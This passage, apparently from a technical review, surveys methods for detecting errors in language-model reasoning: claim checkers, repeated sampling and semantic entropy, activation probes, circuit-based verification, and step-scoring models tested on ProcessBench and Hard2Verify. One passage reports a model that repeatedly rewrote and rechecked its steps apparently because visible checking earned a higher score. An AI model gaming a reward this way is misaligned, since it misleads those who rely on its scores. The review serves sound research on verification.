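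Physicians and models can also differ on how much inference a reader may add. For *MedAgent-R1* (2026), two physicians and GPT-5.5 judged whether the evidence cited for each of 300 claims supported it, and the model agreed with the physicians on 91.3%. Most disagreements concerned claims that needed one step of medical inference. For example, one cited passage advised against a drug if eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is below 30, and the claim said that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needs no dose adjustment. The physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. The stricter reading is reasonable too, since advice against the drug below 30 does not rule out a lower dose at 72.

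A checker's errors change the answer's score as well as individual labels. If a source supports 90% of an answer's claims, a checker that passes 90% of the supported claims and 20% of the unsupported ones will give a score of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83%.

### What splitting does to an argument

Even a perfect checker of single claims would miss many reasoning errors. Take the sentence "sales fell after the price rise, so the price rise caused the fall". A splitter may turn it into "the price rose" and "sales fell afterwards". The company's accounts support both claims, so the score is 100%. But the split removed the causal claim, which was the mistake, since sales may have fallen because a competitor opened next door in the same week.

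Another splitter might keep "the price rise caused the fall in sales" as a separate claim. If a newspaper article contains the same claim, it passes, although the model's argument for it is no stronger. If no source contains it, the checker labels it undecided, even if the model correctly inferred it from good sales data. In both cases, the checker only compares the claim with the sources and never examines whether it follows from the earlier claims.

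Checkers can catch a bad inference from a source to a claim, but not from one claim in the answer to another. Zhang and colleagues' judge, for example, had a category for claims that present an association in the quote as a cause. It put only 12 of the 3,145 claims without full support in that category, perhaps because guidelines are mostly recommendations.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested this weakness in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, had a model break each one into events, and shuffled the events. The model then wrote a new summary in which each event followed the one before. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. In the altered version, Amy goes out with John first, and this seems to provoke Mike's violence, so the summary implies a false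 cause even though each event is true.

The researchers measured how often a checker gives a correct summary a higher score than a misleading one. FActScore did so 50.5% of the time, and guessing would do so 50% of the time. GPT-4o mini, the model FActScore used, was right 64.2% of the time when it read each summary whole. Newer models would probably do better on whole summaries, but a better model would not help FActScore much, because the correct and misleading summaries break down into the same claims.

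Zheng and colleagues' own checker, DoveScore, also compares the order of events in the summary with their order in the source. It multiplies the share of correct events by an order score, which is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Three events form three pairs, so if one pair is reversed, the order score is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. DoveScore scored 65.3%, far better than FActScore but only slightly better than checking the summary as a whole. It would also miss the error about sales, since the events in that sentence are in the right order.

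A splitter can preserve more of the argument. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses a prompt that makes a model list the causal, temporal and other relations in a sentence before splitting it. The causal claim about sales is then less likely to be lost. The checker still has to find a source for that claim, and it does not test the reasoning step that led to it.

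### The migraine example with one trial and with three

Step 2 of the migraine trace is "Trial C found a benefit in its patients", and step 4 is "So the drug removes two migraine days a month". Suppose step 2 cites trial C and step 4 cites trial A.

| Step | Checker sees only the cited trial | Checker sees all three trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Partly supported, because only patients with aura benefited | Partly supported |
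| 4 | Supported, or undecided if the checker is strict about causes | Contradicted by trial B, if the checker takes contrary passages into account |

Of the three trials, only trial C helps to reveal the fault in step 2. A careful checker can find the fault from that trial, but a checker that relies on word overlap might pass the step.

Checking step 4 requires more than the cited trial, because a trial fifteen times as large found no effect. With only the cited trial, a lenient checker would accept the claim because the number matches, while a strict one would call it undecided because the patients in trial A knew what they were taking.

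When the checker has all three trials, the result depends on how it combines them. If one supporting passage is enough, a lenient checker would still accept step 4 because of trial A. If it also looks for contradictions, it will find trial B. It may then have to choose between the two trials, but Jin and colleagues note that Med-V1 does not assess study design or risk of bias.

Readers also find more contradictions when they are shown the passages that contradict a claim. *eTracer* (2026) tested this with 30 people. They found 51.9% of contradictions when they saw both supporting and contradicting passages, 23.4% when they saw only supporting passages, and 27.9% when citations pointed to whole documents.

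The test with three trials also assumes that someone has already found trial B. An answer that described trials A and C accurately but never mentioned trial B would score 100%, because the checker examines only the claims in the answer. Detecting the omission requires a separate list of the evidence the answer should have covered.

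## Clues from repeated sampling and internal activations

Claim checkers compare an answer with a source, but often no source is available. Two kinds of detector don't need one. The first asks the model the same question several times and compares the answers. The second examines the numbers the model computes as it generates its answer.

### Asking the model again

Language models usually choose each next word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) is based on the idea that facts a model has learned well should recur across its answers, while invented details should vary.

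The detector takes one main answer and generates 20 more at a higher temperature. In the best of its five versions, a language model checks whether each extra answer supports each sentence of the main answer. A sentence's score is the fraction of extra answers that don't support it, so if 15 of the 20 don't, it scores 0.75.

Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 encyclopedia-style passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. Annotators found 73% of the sentences at least partly wrong. The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Random flagging would get 0.73, the best measure based on GPT-3's own word probabilities got 0.88, and SelfCheckGPT got 0.93. On the harder task of finding wholly invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented, SelfCheckGPT got 0.53, against 0.30 for random flagging.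 When the researchers replaced the extra answers with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the score rose to 0.65, so a good source still worked better than repeated sampling.

The method takes a lot of computation. Checking a passage took 20 extra answers and, with eight sentences per passage on average, about 160 comparisons. Fewer answers may be enough. With four extra answers, the scores for whole passages matched human ratings almost as well as with 20 (a correlation of 0.76 instead of 0.78).

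### Semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) gave the idea a firmer statistical basis. They wanted to detect "confabulations", meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D.

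The procedure has three stages:

1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group when the question asks for the capital of France. A language model judges entailment.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are. If p is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is minus the sum of p log p over all the groups.

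Suppose that ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. With natural logarithms, which give entropy in units called nats, the result is:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

If all ten answers mean the same thing, there is one group with p = 1, and the entropy is −(1 × ln 1) = 0. Ten answers with different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10 ≈ 2.30. This simpler version of the method only counts answers. The main version also uses the probability the model assigned to each answer, but the two performed about equally well.

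Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, including simple mathematical word problems, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers.

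The program can group answers incorrectly. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the program put the two in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

### Mistakes that every sample repeats

Semantic entropy measures only how much the answers differ. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the ten answers form one group and the entropy is 0, the best possible score. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address systematic reasoning errors or misconceptions learned from bad training data. *Semantic Energy* (2025) adds that language models are very good at repeating the same wrong answer.

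*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that over 68% of one class of confident errors persisted across ten new samples. When a model gave its answer a probability of at least 0.95, agreement between samples barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for one model and 0.52 for another.

Many reasoning errors probably repeat in this way. If the model in the migraine example answered ten times, the invented review in step 3 would probably have different authors or a different year each time, and sampling would expose it. But a model that tends to give too much weight to favourable results might ignore trial B in all ten answers. Its conclusion that the drug removes two migraine days a month would then have an entropy of 0.

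Disagreement between samples does not always mean error, either. A question such as "Name a river in France" has many correct answers, which would fall into many groups. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that even when an answer is wrong, high semantic entropy shows that the model is uncertain but not why.

### Why long traces are hard to group

Grouping by meaning works best when each answer contains a single statement. A 30-step trace contains dozens, and two traces will almost never fully entail each other. For example, one may solve an equation by factoring and another with the quadratic formula. Ten correct traces could therefore form ten groups and get the worst possible score.

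A common workaround is to group only the final answers. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) does this to select traces for training. If the final answers mostly agree, the program accepts the majority answer and one of the traces that led to it. But agreement on the answer is weak evidence that the trace is sound, because flawed traces often reach the correct answer, as in the GRACE test set.

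Another approach is to test one claim at a time. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers computed the entropy of those answers plus the original claim. This method suits claims such as a date of birth. For step 4 of the migraine trace, the question might be "How many migraine days a month does the drug remove?" The answers would show whether the model repeats its conclusion, but not whether the conclusion follows from the trials.

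*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) skips the questions and sorts 25 new samples by whether each one entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither, then computes the entropy of the three groups. Oddly, a claim that all 25 samples contradict gets an entropy of 0, the same as a claim they all entail, whereas SelfCheckGPT would give the contradicted claim its worst score.

### Probes

A single run of a model also contains clues, including the probability the model assigned to each word. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) tracked how a model's uncertainty changed over a reasoning trace. The pattern strongly predicted whether the final answer to a mathematical or logical problem was correct, although the patterns for correct and incorrect traces overlapped. Uncertainty at any one step is harder to interpret because, according to *Revisiting the Uniform Information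 Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025), high uncertainty can mean confusion or a useful search among alternatives, and low uncertainty can mean a sound conclusion or early commitment to a wrong one.

Before a model computes word probabilities, it turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, then recalculates the list in each successive layer. These numbers are called activations, or hidden states. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per word piece.

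A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, such as the chance that a step is wrong. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on steps that people or another model have labelled as right or wrong, without changing the language model itself.

The first such probes judged single statements. As *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Azaria and Mitchell showed in 2023 that probes could predict a statement's truth better than its word probabilities could. In 2024 Kossen and colleagues trained probes to estimate semantic entropy, which avoids most of the computation that sampling requires.

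In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied probes to long reasoning traces while the model was still writing them. They collected over 10,000 traces from three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave each step two labels: whether it introduced something incorrect or unsupported, and whether the reasoning up to that point had gone wrong overall. The second label can change from wrong back to right if the model writing the trace corrects itself.

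The step probe uses a weighted average of the activations within a step. The last word piece counts about 2.7 times as much as the first because its activations can reflect the whole step. AUROC was 0.88 for Llama, 0.87 for Qwen and 0.93 for DeepSeek. The probe classified 93% of DeepSeek's steps correctly, compared with 86% for a detector that never flagged anything, since only 14% of the steps were faulty.

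A second probe estimates whether the trace as a whole has gone wrong. In the examples Lu and colleagues examined, its score rose quickly after an error and fell only after several correct steps. At the last step of a trace, the probe's AUROC was 0.73 for Llama, 0.81 for Qwen and 0.92 for DeepSeek.

Early errors were the hardest to find. In the first third of Llama's traces, the step probe detected only about a third of the faulty steps, compared with over 80% in the last third. This is a serious weakness, because later steps can repeat or build on an early error. Lu and colleagues suggest that evidence of an error is sparse at first and accumulates as the trace goes on.

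### The path of the hidden states

*Where Does Reasoning Break?* (Alvarez and Baheri, 2026) treats a reasoning trace as a path through the model's activation space. Alvarez and Baheri average the activations in each step to get one point per step, then measure how far the path moves between points and how sharply it changes speed or direction. If the points lay on a line at 1, 2, 3 and 8, the moves would be 1, 1 and 5, and the last step would stand out. They hypothesize that the path moves regularly while the reasoning is correct and that the first error causes a jump.

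The method uses two detectors. The "teacher" measures each step relative to the correct steps in the same trace. This requires labels showing which steps are correct, so the teacher is useless in practice, but it can show whether the signal exists. The "student" is trained to imitate the teacher from the activations alone.

On ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions with labelled steps, the teacher had an AUROC of 0.91, the student 0.75 and an ordinary probe 0.68. The student found the first error in 34% of cases, compared with 46% for a simple measure of word-level entropy. On PRM800K, another set of mathematical solutions, the student found it in 93% of cases.

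The teacher's results may exaggerate the signal because the teacher centres its coordinates on the average of the correct steps. If a trace has only one correct step, that step lies exactly at the centre, whatever the model computed.

The student did not transfer to other models. After training on Qwen's activations, it had an AUROC of 0.94 on Qwen but 0.39 on Llama and 0.35 on Mistral, both worse than guessing. It also did poorly on new types of data. Without PRM800K in its training data, it found the first error in that dataset only 10% of the time.

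In the researchers' plot of the path, 84% of first errors lay outside the main region of correct steps, but only 41% of the steps after an error did. A step that is wrong only because of an earlier error, such as step 5 of the migraine trace, may therefore look normal. Alvarez and Baheri also note that no detector based on geometry alone can be guaranteed to find an error that leaves the hidden states indistinguishable from those of correct reasoning.

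### Checking a step through its computational graph

A probe can indicate an error without showing which part of the computation caused it. To get closer to the cause, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) introduced Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), a method developed at Meta, in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. CRV maps the computation behind each reasoning step and trains a classifier on these maps.

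They first made Llama 3.1 8B easier to interpret. Each layer of the model contains a block called a multilayer perceptron, whose activations are hard to interpret because each one contributes to many computations. The researchers replaced each block with a "transcoder", a network trained to produce nearly the same output using 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at once. Some features correspond to recognisable ideas, such as multiplication.

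The program then builds a graph for each step. It starts from the words the model is most likely to produce after the step and works backwards to find which features and input words contributed most to them. The features and words are the nodes of the graph, and the weight of each connection shows how strongly one node influenced another. The program keeps the parts that account for about 80% of the total influence.

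From this graph it extracts three groups of measurements for the classifier:

- **Overall figures:** the number of active features, the probability of the most likely next word and the entropy of the alternatives.
- **Figures for the nodes:** how active and influential the features are, and how many are active in each layer.
- **The shape of the graph:** how densely connected it is, whether a few nodes act as hubs, and how short the path is from input to output.

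The node figures mattered most. Removing them lowered AUROC on arithmetic from 0.92 to 0.88, while removing the shape of the graph lowered it only to 0.91. The classifier does not use the meaning of individual features, so it cannot detect, for instance, that a multiplication feature is active in a step that calls for addition.

The table gives AUROC on three tasks. The last column shows the range of AUROC when the classifier was trained on only one of the other two tasks.

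| Task | Faulty steps | Best method using output probabilities | Best method using activations | CRV | CRV trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 0.2% | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.46–0.62 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.55–0.70 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 6.6% | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.44–0.57 |

CRV beat every method in the comparison, but none of the others judged a step by reading its text. Those that did not use the model's internal activations used only its output probabilities. The results therefore do not show that CRV is better than a critic or a trained scorer that reads text, and an ordinary calculator would also find the arithmetic errors.

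Even an AUROC of 0.92 leaves many false alarms when errors are rare. To catch 95% of the arithmetic errors, CRV had to flag 37% of the correct steps. At those rates, 10,000 steps with 120 errors would produce 114 true alarms and about 3,700 false ones, a precision of 3%.

CRV transferred poorly between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.57 on the word problems, below the 0.63 of the best method using output probabilities. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different kinds of error leave different patterns in the graph. A classifier trained on all three tasks did nearly as well as the specialised ones on arithmetic and slightly better on word problems. But these results, on tasks it was trained on, give no evidence that it would detect a new kind of error, such as a confusion between correlation and cause.

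The researchers also changed some features to see whether the errors would disappear. Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After correctly adding 5 and 9, it multiplied 7 by 14 too early. CRV flagged the step, and the graph contained a very active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero and reran the step, the model added 14 and 7 and reached the correct answer, 147. In another problem, −(5 + 4 × 9), the model subtracted 41 from −1 and got −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature led it to multiply 41 by −1 instead.

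These experiments show that the two features influenced the two errors and were not merely correlated with them. But the researchers describe only these two successes and do not report a success rate or how often the same change would spoil a correct calculation.

### Access to the model and labelled errors

Sampling works with any model that can be asked the same question more than once. Probes and CRV need the activations, which are available for open models but not to ordinary users of most commercial ones. A user could run a closed model's text through an open model and examine the open model's activations or word probabilities instead, but two results suggest this works poorly. Detection was noticeably worse when Manakul and colleagues used word probabilities from the open model LLaMA in place of GPT-3's own, and Alvarez and Baheri's student model failed on unfamiliar models.

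CRV also needs far more computing power than a probe. Training the transcoders took 32 high-end graphics processors, and the program has to build a new graph for every step. Zhao and colleagues present it as a tool for studying errors and say it requires too much computation for routine checking.

All these classifiers need labelled errors, and the labels determine what they can learn. Lu and colleagues had Claude label their traces and told it whether each final answer was correct. They required the last overall label to match the answer's correctness, so a trace with a correct answer had to be labelled as ending on a valid path, and they discarded traces that broke this rule. The second probe therefore learned to treat bad reasoning as sound when it happened to reach a correct answer. This problem remains even though human reviewers agreed with over 96% of the labels they checked, because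 it comes from the rule itself.

Choices about labels may also explain why probes do well in some studies and badly in others. Lu and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.88 on Llama 3.1 8B, while simple probes on the same model scored only 0.53 to 0.56 in Zhao and colleagues' CRV tests. The two studies used different tasks, and they also treated steps after the first error differently. Lu and colleagues kept those steps, and their probe found late errors much more easily than early ones. Zhao and colleagues discarded them because people often disagreed about whether a correct calculation based on a wrong number should count as an error.

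### Faulty reasoning or a hard problem?

Models make more mistakes on hard problems, so a probe can score well just by detecting how hard a problem is. Such a probe would flag sound reasoning about hard questions and miss mistakes on easy ones.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested whether the probe was detecting only difficulty by comparing right and wrong traces for the same problem. The wrong traces had higher error scores by 0.55 to 0.83 standard deviations, so the probe detected more than difficulty. But if both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.65 to 0.72. Across different problems, the probe's AUROC was above 0.9 on five of nine models, probably in part because it was also picking up difficulty.

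One of the CRV experiments raises the same doubt. The researchers also built the graphs at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step being checked. On arithmetic, these early graphs gave an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for graphs built afterwards. On word problems, both gave 0.70. An early graph cannot contain a fault in a step that has not been written, so it may reflect a hard problem or an early sign that the model is about to go wrong. On word problems, at least, CRV seems to predict errors as much as detect them.

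*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) proposes separating the two cases by restarting the model from different points in a failed trace and counting how often it reaches the correct answer. A failure is a "capability gap" if the model cannot recover even from the beginning, and a "near miss" if it can recover from every point tested. A probe that recognised only difficulty should have trouble finding near misses, because the model can solve those problems.

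A reliable signal in a model's activations may not affect what the model writes. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell from the activations whether a passage in the prompt served as an instruction, as evidence or as a distraction. The activations consistently carried this distinction, but it did not reliably constrain the response. A probe might therefore find clear signs of trial B in a model's activations even when the model's answer doesn't take the trial into account.

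## Scoring each step of a solution

Process reward models (models trained to score steps) and critics (general models asked to find errors) judge each step from its text alone. Unlike probes, they don't need the activations of the model that wrote the solution, so they also work on the output of closed models. Researchers have tested both mainly on mathematics, where experts can usually agree on whether a step is right.

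### How the two detectors work

A process reward model is a language model that, instead of predicting the next word, outputs a score between 0 and 1 at the end of each step, based only on the problem and the solution so far. Users pick a threshold and treat the first step that scores below it as the first error. If five steps score 0.97, 0.91, 0.34, 0.62 and 0.20, a threshold of 0.5 puts the first error at step 3, while 0.3 puts it at step 5.

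Developers built models that score each step mainly to reward good steps while training other models, and to pick the best of several solutions to the same problem. Picking a solution requires only a rough ranking, so a step-scoring model can do it well and still be poor at locating errors.

A critic needs no special training, and it can explain its verdict. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model had to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568° (the answer is 152). The model correctly subtracted 360° to get 208°, but then replaced cos 208° with cos(−28°), using the rule that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The critic, an open reasoning model called QwQ-32B-Preview, tested this rule on an angle of 30°. The rule is false, because cos 150° is minus cos 30°, and the critic named the step that used it. A good process reward model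 would also have given that step a low score, but without explaining why.

### Labels from people and from a program

A process reward model learns from labelled solution steps. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues published PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled each step of model-written solutions to competition problems as 1, 0 or −1. Zheng and colleagues trained a scorer on this data and counted only −1 as an error.

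Human labelling is slow and expensive, so Wang and colleagues automated it in *Math-Shepherd* (2024). Their program keeps a solution up to a certain step, discards the rest and has a model complete it several times. The step's label depends on how many completions reach the known correct answer. This method works only for problems with an answer that a program can check, which excludes most proofs.

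Another shortcut is to insert errors into correct solutions. In *FG-PRM*, Li, Luo and Du (2024) had a model add six kinds of error, including miscalculations and invented facts, and trained a separate scorer for each kind. The location of each inserted error is known, but these errors may differ from the ones models make on their own.

### What six successes out of eight measure

Suppose the problem is to find 15% of 80 and add 6. The answer is 12 + 6 = 18, but a model's first step is "15% of 80 is 14". The labelling program has a model complete the solution eight times. In six completions, the model corrects the error and gets 18. In the other two, it adds 6 to 14 and gets 20. The incorrect step is therefore labelled 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75.

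With a threshold of 0.5, this false step counts as correct because the label estimates the chance that the model will reach the right answer from this point, which includes its chance of recovering from a mistake. Conversely, if a problem is so hard that the model solves it only once in eight attempts, a correct first step may get a label of 0.125 and count as faulty.

A completion can also reach the right answer without correcting anything. Zheng and colleagues found a faulty step in 3.5% of the solutions with correct final answers to school word problems, and in 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH, the hardest of their four problem sets. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 1,000 solutions by a small model, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with correct answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with incorrect answers were right.

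The label also depends on which model writes the completions. From the same step, a strong model might succeed 12 times out of 16 and a weak one 4 times, giving labels of 0.75 and 0.25, even though the step's correctness doesn't depend on which model continues from it. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a trained scorer on a much weaker model and found that the scores were systematically higher than that model's actual success rate.

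Chance adds further noise. If the true probability of success is 0.75, exactly six of eight completions will succeed only about 31% of the time, and four or fewer will succeed about 11% of the time.

### Balanced F1

Most tests of these detectors report a balanced F1, although many papers simply call it F1. It is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on correct items and one on faulty items:

balanced F1 = 2 × (accuracy on correct items) × (accuracy on faulty items) ÷ (sum of the two accuracies)

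A verifier that accepts 95% of correct steps but catches only 25% of faulty ones has a balanced F1 of 2 × 0.95 × 0.25 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 0.40, or 40 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The ordinary average of the two accuracies is 60, which makes the verifier look much better. A verifier that accepts every step has a balanced F1 of 0, and so does one that flags every step. The ordinary F1 of a detector that flags everything can be as high as 0.89, as in the migraine example.

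Balanced F1 doesn't depend on how common errors are, which makes test sets easier to compare. But for the same reason, it doesn't show what share of flags will be right in practice. If 10 steps in 100 are faulty, the verifier above will flag an average of 2.5 faulty steps and 4.5 correct ones, a precision of 36%.

### ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench from 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. A detector must identify the first faulty step or mark the solution as having none. The benchmark doesn't score later steps, which avoids the question of how to label steps that build on an earlier mistake.

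At least three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics examined each solution. If the first three disagreed, up to two more examined it, and the researchers kept the solution only if three experts agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, possibly including some of the hardest cases.

The table shows balanced F1 on the easiest and hardest of the four problem sets, and the average over all four.

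| Detector | Type | School word problems | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Process reward model, human labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Critic | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

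The scorer that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K did about as well as Skywork's on school problems and more than twice as well on Omni-MATH. They take this as a sign that human labels generalise better to hard problems, but the comparison is only suggestive because the scorers also differ in other ways, such as their training problems. The best critics did better than both, probably because they can reason about a step at length before judging it. Process reward models later improved considerably, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B reached an average of 78.3.

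### Training without labels, and scores with a stated uncertainty

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, train a scorer with neither human labels nor known answers. They place a plus sign after each step that might be correct and a minus sign after the step that might be the first error. They then record the probability that a language model assigns to those signs. Suppose that for a three-step solution the model gives the plus signs probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The possible verdicts then have these probabilities:

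| Verdict | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First error at step 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| First error at step 2 | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.18 |
| First error at step 3 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.50 |
| No error | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.22 |

The most plausible verdict is an error at step 3. Gadetsky and colleagues put several solutions in one prompt, so that those already marked serve as examples for the rest. They train the scorer to find verdicts that are plausible for the whole group. The group score could be misleadingly high when every solution had the same verdict, so they added a correction.

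The scorer from Gadetsky and colleagues had an average balanced F1 of 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 when the same base model judged each solution separately. The smaller scorer that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels reached 56.5, and Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that their method may lag behind the best supervised models at locating errors. Because the training signal comes from the base model's own judgements, their scorer will probably also miss errors that the base model consistently accepts.

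Their scorer did as well as supervised ones at choosing the best of eight solutions, but this test hardly distinguishes good detectors from bad ones. All ten scorers they compared chose correct answers between 60.0% and 60.8% of the time. Math-Shepherd's scorer and the one trained on PRM800K both got 60.4%, although their ProcessBench scores were 31.5 and 56.5.

Other researchers have kept the completion labels but tried to account for their noise. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a scorer called BetaPRM to predict a range of plausible success rates instead of a single one. It outputs a mean and a "concentration", which is higher when the prediction is more certain. For example, if the mean is 0.75, a concentration of 2 gives a standard deviation of 0.25, and a concentration of 74 gives one of 0.05. The training favors predictions that make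 the observed count, such as 12 successes in 16 completions, likely.

On problems with images, BetaPRM improved accuracy in choosing among 16 solutions by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the base model. It detected faulty steps about as well as a standard scorer, with F1 scores from 0.6 points lower to 1.2 points higher. This is unsurprising, because estimating the success rate more carefully doesn't establish whether a step is correct.

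Qiao and colleagues question whether BetaPRM's estimates are more accurate than a standard scorer's. A scorer is well calibrated if, for example, about three quarters of the completions succeed among steps that it scores at 0.75. On four benchmarks, the average calibration error was 0.26 for a standard scorer and 0.29 for BetaPRM. Their method reduced the error to 0.19. It combines several scorers, giving more weight to those likely to be reliable for each step, and then shifts the combined score downwards.

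Xie and colleagues use checklists instead. GPT-5 compares correct and flawed attempts at a problem and writes a list of things to look for, and a judge model links each item to a particular step. They used the results to train models to solve problems rather than to build a general detector. On a 2025 high-school competition, 46.7% of a model's attempts had a correct answer and no faulty steps, compared with 34.5% when the checklist produced a single score for the whole solution. With the single score, the model also repeatedly rewrote and rechecked its steps in 48.1% of attempts, apparently because visible checking earned a higher score.

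### Hard2Verify

By 2025, models were writing olympiad proofs, but ProcessBench consisted mostly of weaker models' solutions to problems with short answers. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore collected 80 recent problems from ten competitions for *Hard2Verify* and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. After removing unsuitable responses, they had 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. More than three quarters of the solutions were to open-ended problems, so a verifier could not check them by comparing the final answer with a memorized one.

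The labelling took over 500 hours. Annotators spent an average of 90 minutes grading each solution, and reviewing it took another 63. They accepted a step only if it was correct, was adequately justified, and did not rest on an earlier error. They accepted 1,080 steps and rejected 780. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

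The table shows results for some of the 29 verifiers. The first three columns of figures are for judging every step, and the last is for finding the first error.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Faulty steps caught | Balanced F1, every step | Balanced F1, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 | 60.6 |
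| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 | 2.5 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 at finding the first error in Pandit and colleagues' test. That test used harder problems, solutions from stronger models and stricter labelling, and it is unclear how much each contributed to the drop. Judging by the percentages for this scorer, Pandit and colleagues also seem to have tested it on only about half of the solutions, so the comparison with the critics is approximate.

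A balanced F1 of 37 is well above chance for finding the first error, because a guesser would have to pick the right step out of about nine. Pandit and colleagues describe a score below 50 as worse than guessing, but that applies to judging single steps, where flipping a coin would score 50.

Weak verifiers did badly because they accepted nearly every step. Llama 3.3 70B accepted about 1,063 correct steps and 701 faulty ones. Of the steps it accepted, 60% were correct, barely more than the 58% among all steps. It flagged only 96 steps, but about 79 of those were faulty. A user could reasonably act on a flag from such a model, but its approval is almost no evidence that a step is correct.

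In the examples that Pandit and colleagues inspected, the verifier Seed-OSS-36B accepted claims that lacked enough support. It approved a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general result after proving it at a single point, and another in which Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out.

The wording of the task also affects scores. The researchers asked models either to find the first error directly or to judge every step, in which case the first rejected step counted as the error. Judging every step raised GPT-5's score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6.

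### Self-verification and extra computation

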